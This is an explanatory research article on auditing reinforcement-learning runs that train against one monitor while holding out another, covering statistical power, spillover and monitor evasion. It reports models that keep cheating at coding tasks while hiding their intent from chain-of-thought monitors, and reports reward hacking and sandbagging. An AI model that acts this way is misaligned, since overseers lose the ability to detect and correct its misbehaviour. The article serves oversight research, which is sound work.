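# Statistical power and false alarms in audits that compare a trained-against oversight score with a held-out one

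## What the audit compares, and why a monitor is kept out of training

Companies that train large language models use monitors to look for misbehaviour. A monitor automatically examines what a model did and scores how suspicious it looks. Some monitors are language models that read the transcript of the work, often including the chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Others are probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) as input.

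A developer can watch an oversight score without training on it, or can use it in training so that the model learns to avoid whatever the monitor flags. Training on the score makes it harder to interpret. An audit can help by comparing this trained-against score with a held-out score, which comes from a monitor that no training step uses. Decoupling has occurred when the trained-against score improves more than the behaviour it stands for, and a held-out score that lags behind is a sign of it. Because auditors work from samples, they also have to distinguish a real difference between the scores from chance.

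### How a score enters the reward

Much of the training at issue is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and the network is updated to make high-reward attempts more likely. An episode is one attempt with its full transcript. To train against a monitor, the developer subtracts the monitor's score from the reward.

For example, a programming task might give a model 1 point when its code passes the tests, minus a monitor's suspicion score. In one episode, the model writes an honest solution, the monitor returns a score of 0.1, and the reward is 0.9. In another, the model copies the expected answers into the code and says so, so the score is 0.9 and the reward is 0.1. If the model copies the answers again but writes a bland paragraph about edge cases instead, the monitor returns 0.1 and the reward is 0.9. Training then reinforces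 the disguised cheating as much as the honest solution.

A monitor's average can therefore fall because the model misbehaves less or because it misbehaves in ways the monitor no longer detects. The average alone doesn't show which happened. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a coding model under such penalties and found the same near-zero reading in runs where the model cheated occasionally and in runs where it cheated almost every time.

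A developer can also train against a probe. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, distinguishes adding a probe's score to the reward from adding it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces directly. When the probe is in the loss, training calculates at every update how to change the network to lower the probe's score, which is also how to break the probe. If the probe is only in the reward, evasions have to be found by trial and error. Nanda does not know how much protection that gives, and one commenter guessed that it makes things worse, because evasions found this way might also fool other probes.

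### The running example

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training for episodes that monitor A flags, and keeps monitor B out of training. Each monitor either flags an episode or does not. Before training, each flags 2.0% of episodes. After training, A flags 0.5% and B flags 1.0%.

| Share of episodes | Both flag | A only | B only | Neither | A in total | B in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
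| Before training | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| After training | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A's rate has dropped by 1.5 percentage points and B's by 1.0. The gap is the fall in the trained-against score minus the fall in the held-out score, which is 0.5 percentage points here.

After training, B alone flags 0.8% of episodes, or 80 in 10,000, compared with 50 before training. Some of the 80 may be misbehaviour that A used to catch and now misses, such as cheating that the model no longer mentions in its reasoning. Others may be harmless episodes that B flags by mistake, and training could have made such mistakes more common if it changed how the model writes. A also had blind spots from the start, since B alone flagged 50 episodes before the penalty had any effect. If training had removed only the misbehaviour that A could see, and changed nothing else, that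 number would have stayed at about 50. Chance might account for the extra 30 in a small sample; otherwise somebody has to read the transcripts to explain them.

This comparison cannot find misbehaviour that escapes both monitors, which would be among the 98.7% of episodes that neither flags. The comparison also depends on B staying as accurate as it was. Spillover, in which training against one monitor changes another that took no part in training, can reduce B's accuracy.

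### MacDermott's argument for holding a test back

Leaving B out of training makes the penalty easier to dodge than a penalty on both monitors would be, but it keeps B available as a final check. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that a misalignment detector is much more useful as a final check than as a training signal. In his thought experiment, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) retells in a survey of the question, a developer has a list of training ideas, only 10% of which yield an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

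Of every 100 models trained from the list, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned. Nine of the aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are aligned, so a developer who discards each failure and tries another idea until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

The developer might instead penalise the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, so that for every misaligned model that fails, there is an equally misaligned model with almost the same weights that passes. Training then nudges misaligned models into passing, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%, where it started. He considers this outcome likely but does not claim to prove it, because nobody can be sure what path training will take. He compares two donors who each want to give £1,000,000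 to somebody who speaks French. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts the sentence on a poster that also announces the prize, and the first passer-by gets a chatbot to translate it.

The 50% figure depends on generous assumptions. If only 1 model in 100 is aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then resampling until a model passes gives about a 2% chance that the passing model is aligned. MacDermott acknowledges this. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either halt AI development or train against the detector, and a weak test leaves that developer in a bad position however they use it.

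Training ideas may also succeed or fail together. One commenter expected alignment to be either easy, with many of the ideas working, or hard, with almost none working. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a direct reply to MacDermott, raises a similar objection, that the ideas come from one community, often from the same people, so each failure is evidence that the others will fail too. This can lower the chance of ending up with an aligned model. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do, which keeps the average at 10%. If 20% work, 69% of the models that pass are aligned. If none work, the developer keeps retraining until a misaligned model passes. The overall chance of an aligned model is then about 35%.

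A stronger argument in the same reply is that training on a test can raise the share of aligned models even while it spoils the test, so the developer should care about the combined effect. If training on MacDermott's test made it worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by holding the test out. Resampling is also expensive. On MacDermott's figures, a pass takes between five and six training runs on average, and a company that pays billions for each run may not be willing to do that many.

 

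But winning that argument would be of little use to an auditor, because a test used in training is still a poor measuring instrument. The reply agrees, and advises anyone who only wants to measure alignment to keep the test out of the training objective.

### The debate over training on detectors

The main argument against training on detectors is that it selects for concealment. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warns that developers could lose the ability to monitor the chain of thought and asks them to weigh that risk when making decisions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scales does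 not appear to do meaningful damage to this ability, but penalising a model for what the monitor flags puts more direct pressure on its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an OpenAI experiment in which a model under such a penalty kept cheating at coding tasks but stopped making it obvious in its reasoning. The monitor saw the reasoning and not the actions, so the model could avoid the penalty by hiding its intent.

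On the other side, Nanda points out that all training optimises a proxy for the behaviour developers want, and sees no principled reason to allow this for outputs but not for internals. A probe might capture things that are hard to specify otherwise, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, expects training against caught misbehaviour to remove misbehaviour in general, on the hypothesis that a model's inclinations change faster than its abilities.

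The experiments give this side some support. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by the research group FAR on lie detectors. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught over 80%, and under some other training settings, they lied less than 25% of the time. But the researchers could tell honesty from evasion because their dataset paired truthful answers with deceptive ones, and a developer seldom has such data during an ordinary training run.

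Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, said the held-out detector is the central issue, because a developer who trains against a model's internals and sees the bad behaviour vanish may only have obscured the internals. Nanda replied that "held-out detector" covers many tools, and that some may keep working when others fail. He also doubts that interpretability, the study of those internals, is good enough yet to serve as a test, and he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

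*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* raises a more basic doubt about whether held-out signals are as essential to alignment as held-out data are to ordinary machine learning. Its author notes that parents do not usually avoid teaching a child good behaviour in some situations just to test whether the rest of the upbringing worked. The author concedes that the analogy is imperfect and would still like some signals held out, but might accept held-out signals that resemble the training signals if this allowed much more bad behaviour to be trained away. A critic answered that only a held-out measure can show whether training produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. The critic has the better case on that narrower point, because the author's alternative is to think through the training setup and judge which outcome is likelier, which the author admits is not rigorous.

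### False alarms, misses, power and sample size

A false alarm occurs when an audit reports a decoupling that does not exist. Suppose an auditor compares two batches of episodes from the same saved copy of a model. No training separates them, so the true gap is zero, but the counts of flags will usually differ a little. If the auditor treats any difference as divergence, the audit will often raise a false alarm. The auditor chooses in advance how many false alarms to accept, and this limit is called the false-alarm budget.

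A miss is a real gap that raises no alarm. In the running example, B alone flags 0.8% of episodes after training, so an auditor who samples only 200 episodes has about a one in five chance of drawing none of the flagged ones.

Power is the probability that the audit raises an alarm when a gap of a stated size exists. The same idea applies to any search for a fault. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic exposed its model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The article estimates that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the error if the inspector knew what to look for. At that rate, 100 samples have a better than 99.9% chance of including at least one affected episode. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would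 have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one.

Sample size is the number of observations behind a result. An auditor needs about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 0.01% of them. Audits of training have to count runs as well as episodes, because 10,000 episodes from one run give a good picture of that run but little evidence of what a second run with different random choices would produce.

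Low power matters most when an audit finds nothing. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders, the models that score episodes for the reward, had accidentally seen the chain of thought, and its investigation found no easily measured effect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* treats this as moderately strong evidence that the accident did little harm. The review adds that the measurements could not rule out a grader whose verdict changed 1% of the time. With training on such a scale, even weaker pressure might produce a model that no longer mentions misaligned goals in its reasoning, according to the review.

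## Choosing the gap to be tested

The gap in the running example is a difference of differences between the two monitors' flag rates:

Gap = (A before − A after) − (B before − B after) = (2.0 − 0.5) − (2.0 − 1.0) = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 percentage points

A gap of 0.5 points is 50 flags in 10,000 episodes. The gap depends only on discordant episodes, which one monitor flags and the other does not, because episodes that both monitors flag cancel out. Before training, B alone and A alone each flagged 0.5% of episodes, so the gap was zero. After training, B alone flagged 0.8% and A alone flagged 0.3%, so the gap was 0.5 points.

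### Why the scores before training matter

Comparing the two scores only after training gives the right gap only if the monitors agreed before training. They did in the running example, where the gap is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Suppose B had instead flagged 1.0% of episodes before training and 0.5% after. Both monitors would end at 0.5%, so the auditor would find no gap, although A fell by 1.5 points and B by only 0.5. The comparison can also show a gap when both rates fell equally. If B is a stricter monitor that flags 3.5% before training and 2.0% after, both rates fall by 1.5 points, yet the final scores differ by 1.5 points.

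Subtracting the starting scores removes a constant difference between the monitors, but not a difference in sensitivity. Suppose misbehaviour falls from 2% of episodes to 1%, A always catches 80% of it and B 40%, and neither flags a good episode. A's rate falls from 1.6% to 0.8%, and B's from 0.8% to 0.4%. A's rate has fallen by 0.4 points more than B's, even though no decoupling has occurred.

Both rates halved in that case, so an auditor who compared proportional falls would have avoided the mistake. But proportional falls are noisy when there are few flags, and they mislead when one monitor has more false positives than the other, because false positives remain after the misbehaviour has gone. If the auditor has labelled episodes, a better remedy is to set the thresholds before training so that both monitors flag about the same share of bad episodes and about the same share of good ones.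 If neither monitor's accuracy then changes, the expected gap is zero.

### Earlier uses in schools and reward models

Education researchers used this design long before anyone trained a language model against a monitor. When a state rewards or punishes schools for their results on a test, teachers have a reason to prepare pupils for that test in particular. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The validity of gains in scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, compared gains on Kentucky's high-stakes state test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carries no such consequences. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* uses "test score inflation" to mean gains on a high-stakes test that outpace gains on a low-stakes one, and reports considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

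Such a gap can have more than one cause. The two tests may cover different material, or pupils may not try as hard when the result doesn't count. In Kentucky, separate evidence about the cause came from a survey that asked people about the gains in their own schools, reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). Respondents credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. The choice of comparison test also matters. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* began with an odd relationship between the state test and tests the researchers had given in a few schools. Those schools did not represent Texas, so the researchers used NAEP to look at the whole state.

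*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a similar gap in machine learning under controlled conditions. A reward model is a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and developers use its score as the reward. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used one large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both scores. They shifted every reward model's scale so that the untrained model's average score was zero. Both scores therefore start at zero, and the gap between them at any later point is a difference of differences, here between two gains instead of two falls.

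The researchers measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's distribution of answers departs from the original one. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed one of two formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

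Here α sets the early improvement, β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces it, and both depend on the proxy. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended n to 60,000. But they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so their laws predict the gold curve but not the gap.

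Gao and colleagues also show that a gap can open while the true objective is still improving. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score. An auditor with enough episodes would detect this gap too, so a positive gap does not prove that the model's behaviour has got worse. In the experiments, the gold score eventually fell, which would not happen under these assumptions.

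Later work extended the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without training a reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. But these methods produce no proxy score, so there is no gap to calculate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) considers the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, which must affect both the gold curve and the point where it turns down. Gao and colleagues had found that more data improved gold scores, but their coefficients varied less regularly with data than with model size.

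*Better Call Reward* (2026) makes the same comparison for a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its text. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, a difference of 0.99. After calibrating against the warm-up period, the paper estimates the unmatched gain at about 1.10.

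In both experiments the researchers had a score they could treat as the truth. Monitor B is fallible, so an auditor also has to know how training can change a monitor's scores.

### Evasion and degradation

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which an episode is flagged. Evasion means that bad episodes look less suspicious than they did, and degradation means that the monitor has become worse at telling bad episodes from good ones, but either can happen without the other.

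A hypothetical monitor scores episodes from 0 to 100 and flags any score above 40. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, around a mean of 20 for good episodes and 40 for bad ones. The model misbehaves in 2% of episodes in every row of this table.

| | Mean score, good | Mean score, bad | Flag rate | Recall at threshold 40 | Recall with false-positive rate held at 2.3% | AUROC |
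|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 40 | 3.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.92 |
| Evasion only | 10 | 30 | 0.4% | 16% | 50% | 0.92 |
| Degradation only | 30 | 40 | 16.6% | 50% | 16% | 0.76 |
| Both | 20 | 30 | 2.5% | 16% | 16% | 0.76 |

In the second row, the model has learned to write everything more blandly. The flag rate drops by a factor of seven with no change in behaviour, but the monitor still separates good episodes from bad ones equally well, and a developer could restore the old recall by lowering the threshold to 30. In the third row, honest episodes look more suspicious than before, perhaps because the model now rambles about edge cases in all of them. Bad episodes look as bad as before, but the monitor is much less useful because the developer must either accept many more false positives or raise the threshold and miss most of the misbehaviour. In the last row, only the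 bad episodes become blander, and both problems occur. The flag rate hardly moves because most of the flags were already false positives.

### What each measure misses

The flag rate is the only measure in the table that needs no labels, so an auditor can calculate it on ordinary training episodes. However, it mixes how often the model misbehaves with how well the monitor detects misbehavior. The other measures need episodes labeled good or bad. Those episodes must come from the model at each checkpoint, because an unchanged text monitor will give an old transcript the same score, apart from any randomness in its output.

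Mean suspicion on bad episodes shows evasion directly and needs no threshold, but it leaves out good episodes, so it would miss the degradation in the third row. Recall at a fixed threshold also leaves out good episodes, so it needs to be reported with the false-positive rate. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a model had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning. One form of further training raised the monitor's recall from 1.4% to 54.5%, but the monitor then also flagged 20.1% of the episodes without cheating. If 2% of episodes contained cheating, about 19 in every 20 flags would be false.

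Recall at a fixed false-positive rate deals with this by moving the threshold until the monitor flags, say, 1% of good episodes. This measure is close to what a developer cares about, because people can check only a limited number of flags. But resetting the threshold at each checkpoint hides a uniform shift like the one in the second row. Placing the threshold also takes many good episodes. With 200, a 1% rate depends on the two highest scores.

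AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad episode scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A related measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the difference between the average scores of bad and good episodes, measured in standard deviations. In the first row of the table, it is (40 − 20)/10 = 2.

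If both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, one measure gives the other. Subtract a random good score from a random bad one. The result also follows a bell curve, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2σ, and AUROC is the probability that it exceeds zero:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A d′ of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92, and a d′ of 1 gives 0.76. The formula fails when scores pile up at the ends of the scale, and language models often give nearly every episode a suspicion of 0 or 1.

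AUROC doesn't require scores to follow bell curves, but it averages over false-positive rates that no developer would tolerate. A monitor with bell-curve scores and a d′ of 1 has an AUROC of 0.76, but it catches only about 9% of bad episodes at a 1% false-positive rate. A monitor that scores 52% of bad episodes above every good one, and the rest as if they were good, has the same AUROC but catches more than half of the bad episodes at that false-positive rate. Training could turn the second monitor into the first without changing AUROC. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage by AI agents, reports both AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which helps to expose such a change. However, it sets its thresholds on the same episodes that it evaluates, which tends to inflate recall.

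The gap in flag rates is the sensible default for the audit, because the auditor can calculate it on any run and on large numbers of episodes. A smaller labelled set can then show whether either monitor's recall or false-positive rate changed between the two checkpoints. Without those labels, an auditor who finds a gap cannot tell whether A's recall fell or B's false-positive rate rose.

### OpenAI's monitorability metric

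Another candidate for the held-out score is a standard test of how much a model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and built 13 evaluations of it across 24 environments. Its metric is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as sensitivity times specificity. Sensitivity is the same as recall, and specificity is the share of good episodes that the monitor does not flag.

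A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Flagging half of episodes at random scores 0.25. The product does not depend directly on how common misbehaviour is, unlike plain accuracy, which would be 98% for a monitor that never flags anything if 2% of episodes were bad. But the product gives the two error rates equal weight, so a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81, the same as one with 81% recall and no false positives. In 10,000 episodes with 200 bad ones, the first monitor raises 980 false alarms.

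One of OpenAI's three types of evaluation, the outcome-property evaluation, tests whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as cheating on a coding task. Another, the process evaluation, uses problems with few possible solutions and tests whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of OpenAI's evaluations and reports only sensitivity for the process evaluations.

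In an intervention evaluation, the evaluator changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. The total effect is 60 percentage points, so the hint accounts for at least 60/80, or 75%, of the hinted answers given with it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the share of those answers in which the monitor detects the hint's influence, divides it by this minimum, and caps the result at 1. If the monitor detects the influence in 60% of those answers, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8.

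No one can say which answers make up the 75%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the hint causes an answer only if the model would have answered differently without it, and observed results cannot generally show whether this is true of a single answer. Some of the monitor's detections may therefore be answers the model would have given without the hint.

OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning does little damage to monitorability comes from two training runs and concerns the side effects of ordinary training. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) tested deliberate pressure by comparing a reward for the task alone with one that also rewarded the model for getting past a monitor of its reasoning. The added reward lowered the monitor's accuracy further in all three environments (coding, mathematics and formal proofs).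 In mathematics and formal proofs, however, accuracy dropped sharply even under the task reward alone, so an auditor would be wrong to blame the added reward for the whole drop. A control run that is identical except for omitting the added reward shows how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

Deliberate pressure can push g-mean² close to zero. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a model was trained to cheat while evading the monitor. The monitor then caught only 1.4% of its cheating, so its g-mean² was at most 0.014. The retraining described above raised it to about 0.44.

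Noise can look like this kind of loss. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes an evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which g-mean² appeared to fall late in one of OpenAI's training runs. The original method kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have a positive effect. With 30 samples each with and without the intervention, about half of the problems with no real effect look positive by chance. As the model sandbagged less, these problems made up a larger share of those kept, and the monitor's score fell because it did not detect sandbagging that had not occurred.

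Keeping only problems whose effect is large relative to its standard error creates a new bias. If the outcome occurs about half the time, a problem with no real effect passes only when chance produces an apparent effect of about 25 points, which the metric then counts as real. The April 2026 release therefore uses 60% of the samples to select problems with an effect of more than 1.96 standard errors and calculates the metric on the other 40%, so a chance effect in the selection samples no longer inflates the estimate.

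Fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems passed this filter from about step 600 onwards, so Guan and colleagues now treat the metric as too unreliable to report for those steps. The correction removes a false alarm but also reduces power somewhat. With 18 samples on each side and rates near one half, a problem needs an apparent effect of roughly 30 points to pass, so the filter will usually discard a problem with a real effect of 10 points.

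g-mean² can also stay steady despite a loss confined to one rare subject. Redwood Research, for example, worries about a model that no longer mentions misaligned goals. If such goals had come up in only 0.1% of the episodes that a faulty grader scored, and the rest of the reasoning stayed the same, the monitorability score would not change. A broad test of monitorability is therefore a poor held-out score to pair with a penalty on one specific behaviour. The auditor needs a second monitor that looks for the same behaviour as the first.

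## Whether the held-out score is really untouched

A held-out monitor (B) that looks for the same behaviour as the trained-against monitor (A) may have the same weaknesses. Keeping B out of the reward stops training from pushing B's score down directly, but training still changes the model that B scores, because the model adapts to A. If B starts to miss the same misbehaviour as A, both scores fall and the gap between them shrinks, so the auditor may conclude that the model has improved.

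### A decline that both monitors share

Suppose part of A's fall is real, because the model misbehaves less, and the rest is spurious, because A now misses misbehaviour that it used to catch. Call the real part R and the spurious part Δ. B's score should fall by R as well. If B also inherits a share β of the spurious part, then:

- Fall in A = R + Δ
- Fall in B = R + βΔ
- Gap = (R + Δ) − (R + βΔ) = (1 − β)Δ

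β measures the spillover from A to B. When β is 0, the gap equals the whole spurious fall. When β is 1, the expected gap is zero however badly both monitors have failed.

Spillover also raises the number of episodes the auditor needs. The random error in a flag rate shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many episodes. If the noise per episode stays about the same, spillover that shrinks the gap to 1 − β of its original size multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − β)².

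| β | Gap when the spurious fall is 1 point | Episodes needed, relative to β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

In the running example, A fell by 1.5 points and B by 1.0. Without spillover, 0.5 points of A's fall are spurious and 1.0 is real. If β is 0.5, 1.0 point is spurious and only 0.5 are real. If β is two-thirds, A's whole fall is spurious and the model misbehaves as often as before. If β is any higher, the model misbehaves more often than before. The same flags are consistent with all of these cases. A larger sample would measure the 0.5-point gap between the two falls more precisely but would not show which case is true.

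Spillover can also widen the gap, if it raises B's false-positive rate.

### Spillover between language models and probes

To estimate β, someone has to train a model against one monitor and then test the others on labelled episodes. The research group Aether did this in 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, in a coding environment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues. A program there earns the reward if it passes one public test, so the model can cheat by writing the expected answer into the code.

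The model received 1 point for passing the test, minus a penalty proportional to a monitor's suspicion score. Many runs subtracted the full score. Others subtracted half of it, or raised its weight from zero during the run, to give cheating more chance to develop.

The researchers compared six monitors. Four were language-model monitors, built from a weaker model (Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example cheats) and a stronger one (Deepseek-chat, 0.99). Each model had one version that read only the output and one that also read the chain of thought. The other two were probes, one trained on honest and cheating solutions to the same coding problems. The probes scored the trained model's text by passing it through a frozen copy of the original model, so any change in their scores came from changes in the text, not changes inside the trained model's network.

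In each of a few dozen runs, the researchers penalised the model using one monitor's score and tracked the scores of all six. They averaged d′ and the suspicion scores of cheating episodes, using only runs in which the model had cheated in more than 10% of episodes at some point.

Most monitors lost a little d′, the measure of how well they separate cheating from honest work, even in control runs with no penalty, probably because the episodes changed as the model cheated more. After the researchers subtracted this loss, training against a probe still lowered d′ considerably for all the language-model monitors. Training against a weak language-model monitor lowered it for the probes, while training against a strong one seemed to raise it for most of the other monitors. The researchers say they could not have predicted even whether training against one kind of monitor, probe or language model,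 would raise or lower d′ for the other.

The intervals around these averages were wide. Training against a probe appeared to hurt the language-model monitors more than it hurt the other probe, but the researchers had little confidence in that comparison. They also could not explain why a penalised monitor sometimes lost less d′ than monitors that were not penalised.

The researchers calculated a slope similar to β, but using average suspicion of cheating episodes instead of flag rates. It is the fall in a held-out monitor's score for each unit of fall in the penalised monitor's score. When they penalised a strong language-model monitor, the slope for the weak monitors was about 1 or higher. A developer who penalises its best monitor and holds out a weaker one could therefore end up with an audit that detects nothing. However, the strong monitor's scores hardly moved, often only from 1.0 to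 0.9, so this slope extrapolates from small changes.

The slopes were lower when the researchers penalised a weak monitor. In one of their examples, a fall of 0.10 in the weak output-only monitor's score goes with a fall of 0.011 in a probe's score, a slope of 0.11. If β were that low, the auditor would need only about 26% more episodes. When the researchers penalised a probe, the weak language-model monitors may have become slightly less suspicious, but the 90% interval included zero.

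The slopes for average suspicion also tended to be higher than the slopes for d′. Held-out monitors were therefore more likely to give cheating lower scores than to lose their ability to tell it from honest work. This is encouraging because a new threshold can compensate for lower scores, but the researchers were unsure how seriously to take the result.

In one run, researchers trained a model against the weak monitor that read its chain of thought and output, and even a strong held-out monitor with the same inputs lost much of its accuracy. The strong monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. If its scores followed bell curves, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would have dropped from about 92% to 14%. The weak monitors and both probes could no longer separate cheating from honest work.

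The strong monitor still gave cheating episodes high suspicion scores in that run, but its scores for honest episodes had risen too. Its flag rate would probably have stayed steady or risen while the penalised monitor's fell, leaving a large gap between them. An auditor would have been right to raise an alarm, but many of the extra flags would have been false positives, and the size of the gap would have been a poor measure of the amount of cheating.

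These results all come from one model and one environment, and the researchers warn against relying on any single correlation. They expect that developers who train against language-model monitors and check with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine. They still advise against assuming, without evidence or a theoretical reason, that a held-out monitor will stay accurate.

### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

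Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that testing monitors before training predicts little, so choosing monitors that do well on such a test may not avoid these problems. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, with ten random seeds per condition, enough to estimate roughly how much runs differ. The model could cheat by overwriting the tests in a coding task, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis in a medical chat, or inventing facts in a biography.

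Before training, two language-model judges had almost the same accuracy on the coding task: 85.2% for GLM 5.1 and 85.7% for Qwen3 235B. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although the researchers say they would need to test more judges to be sure. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. In the biography task, a probe with 68% recall on its test data caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training.

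The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

The rewards in the coding task help explain this. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, but a 90% accurate monitor imposes a 3-point penalty on it nine times in ten, leaving an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that runs and 3 more if it is correct, which happens about 35% of the time. Occasional false alarms reduce its average to 1.25, which is still more than cheating earns. The monitor stays 90% accurate throughout training because its errors are random, so the model can't learn to exploit them. A real monitor's errors follow patterns that a model can learn, so an accuracy figure measured before training can soon be out of date.

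Patterned errors are a problem for held-out monitors too, because B may make the same errors as A. Wong and colleagues tested this by using three judges that had not been used in training to score three of the runs trained against Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 235B's accuracy had fallen by 43%. Dividing each held-out judge's fall in accuracy by 43% gives a rough estimate of β.

| Held-out judge | Fall in accuracy (95% interval) | Implied β | Episodes needed, relative to β = 0 |
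|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% (19% to 50%) | 0.79 | 23 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% (14% to 51%) | 0.77 | 18 times |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% (12% to 48%) | 0.70 | 11 times |

These figures are very uncertain. At the bottom of GLM 5.1's interval, the required sample would only double, but the top of every interval exceeds 43%, where no sample would be enough. Accuracy is also not the same as a flag rate, and some of the fall might have happened without a penalty. The researchers used one basic prompt for all the judges, which makes shared weaknesses more likely, and they suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the effect. Still, the result should worry an auditor who plans to train against one language-model judge and hold out another with similar instructions.

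Probes in different parts of the network may share less. Wong and colleagues penalised a probe at layer 22 of the model's 36 layers and followed probes at four other layers, all trained on the same data. They compared each probe's score on the trained model's activations with its score on the original model's activations, which isolates changes inside the network. At layer 22, the score fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.37. The score fell somewhat at layer 18, did not fall at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A held-out probe far from the penalised layer might therefore avoid this form of spillover. Changes in what the model writes, the form of spillover Aether measured, could still affect it.

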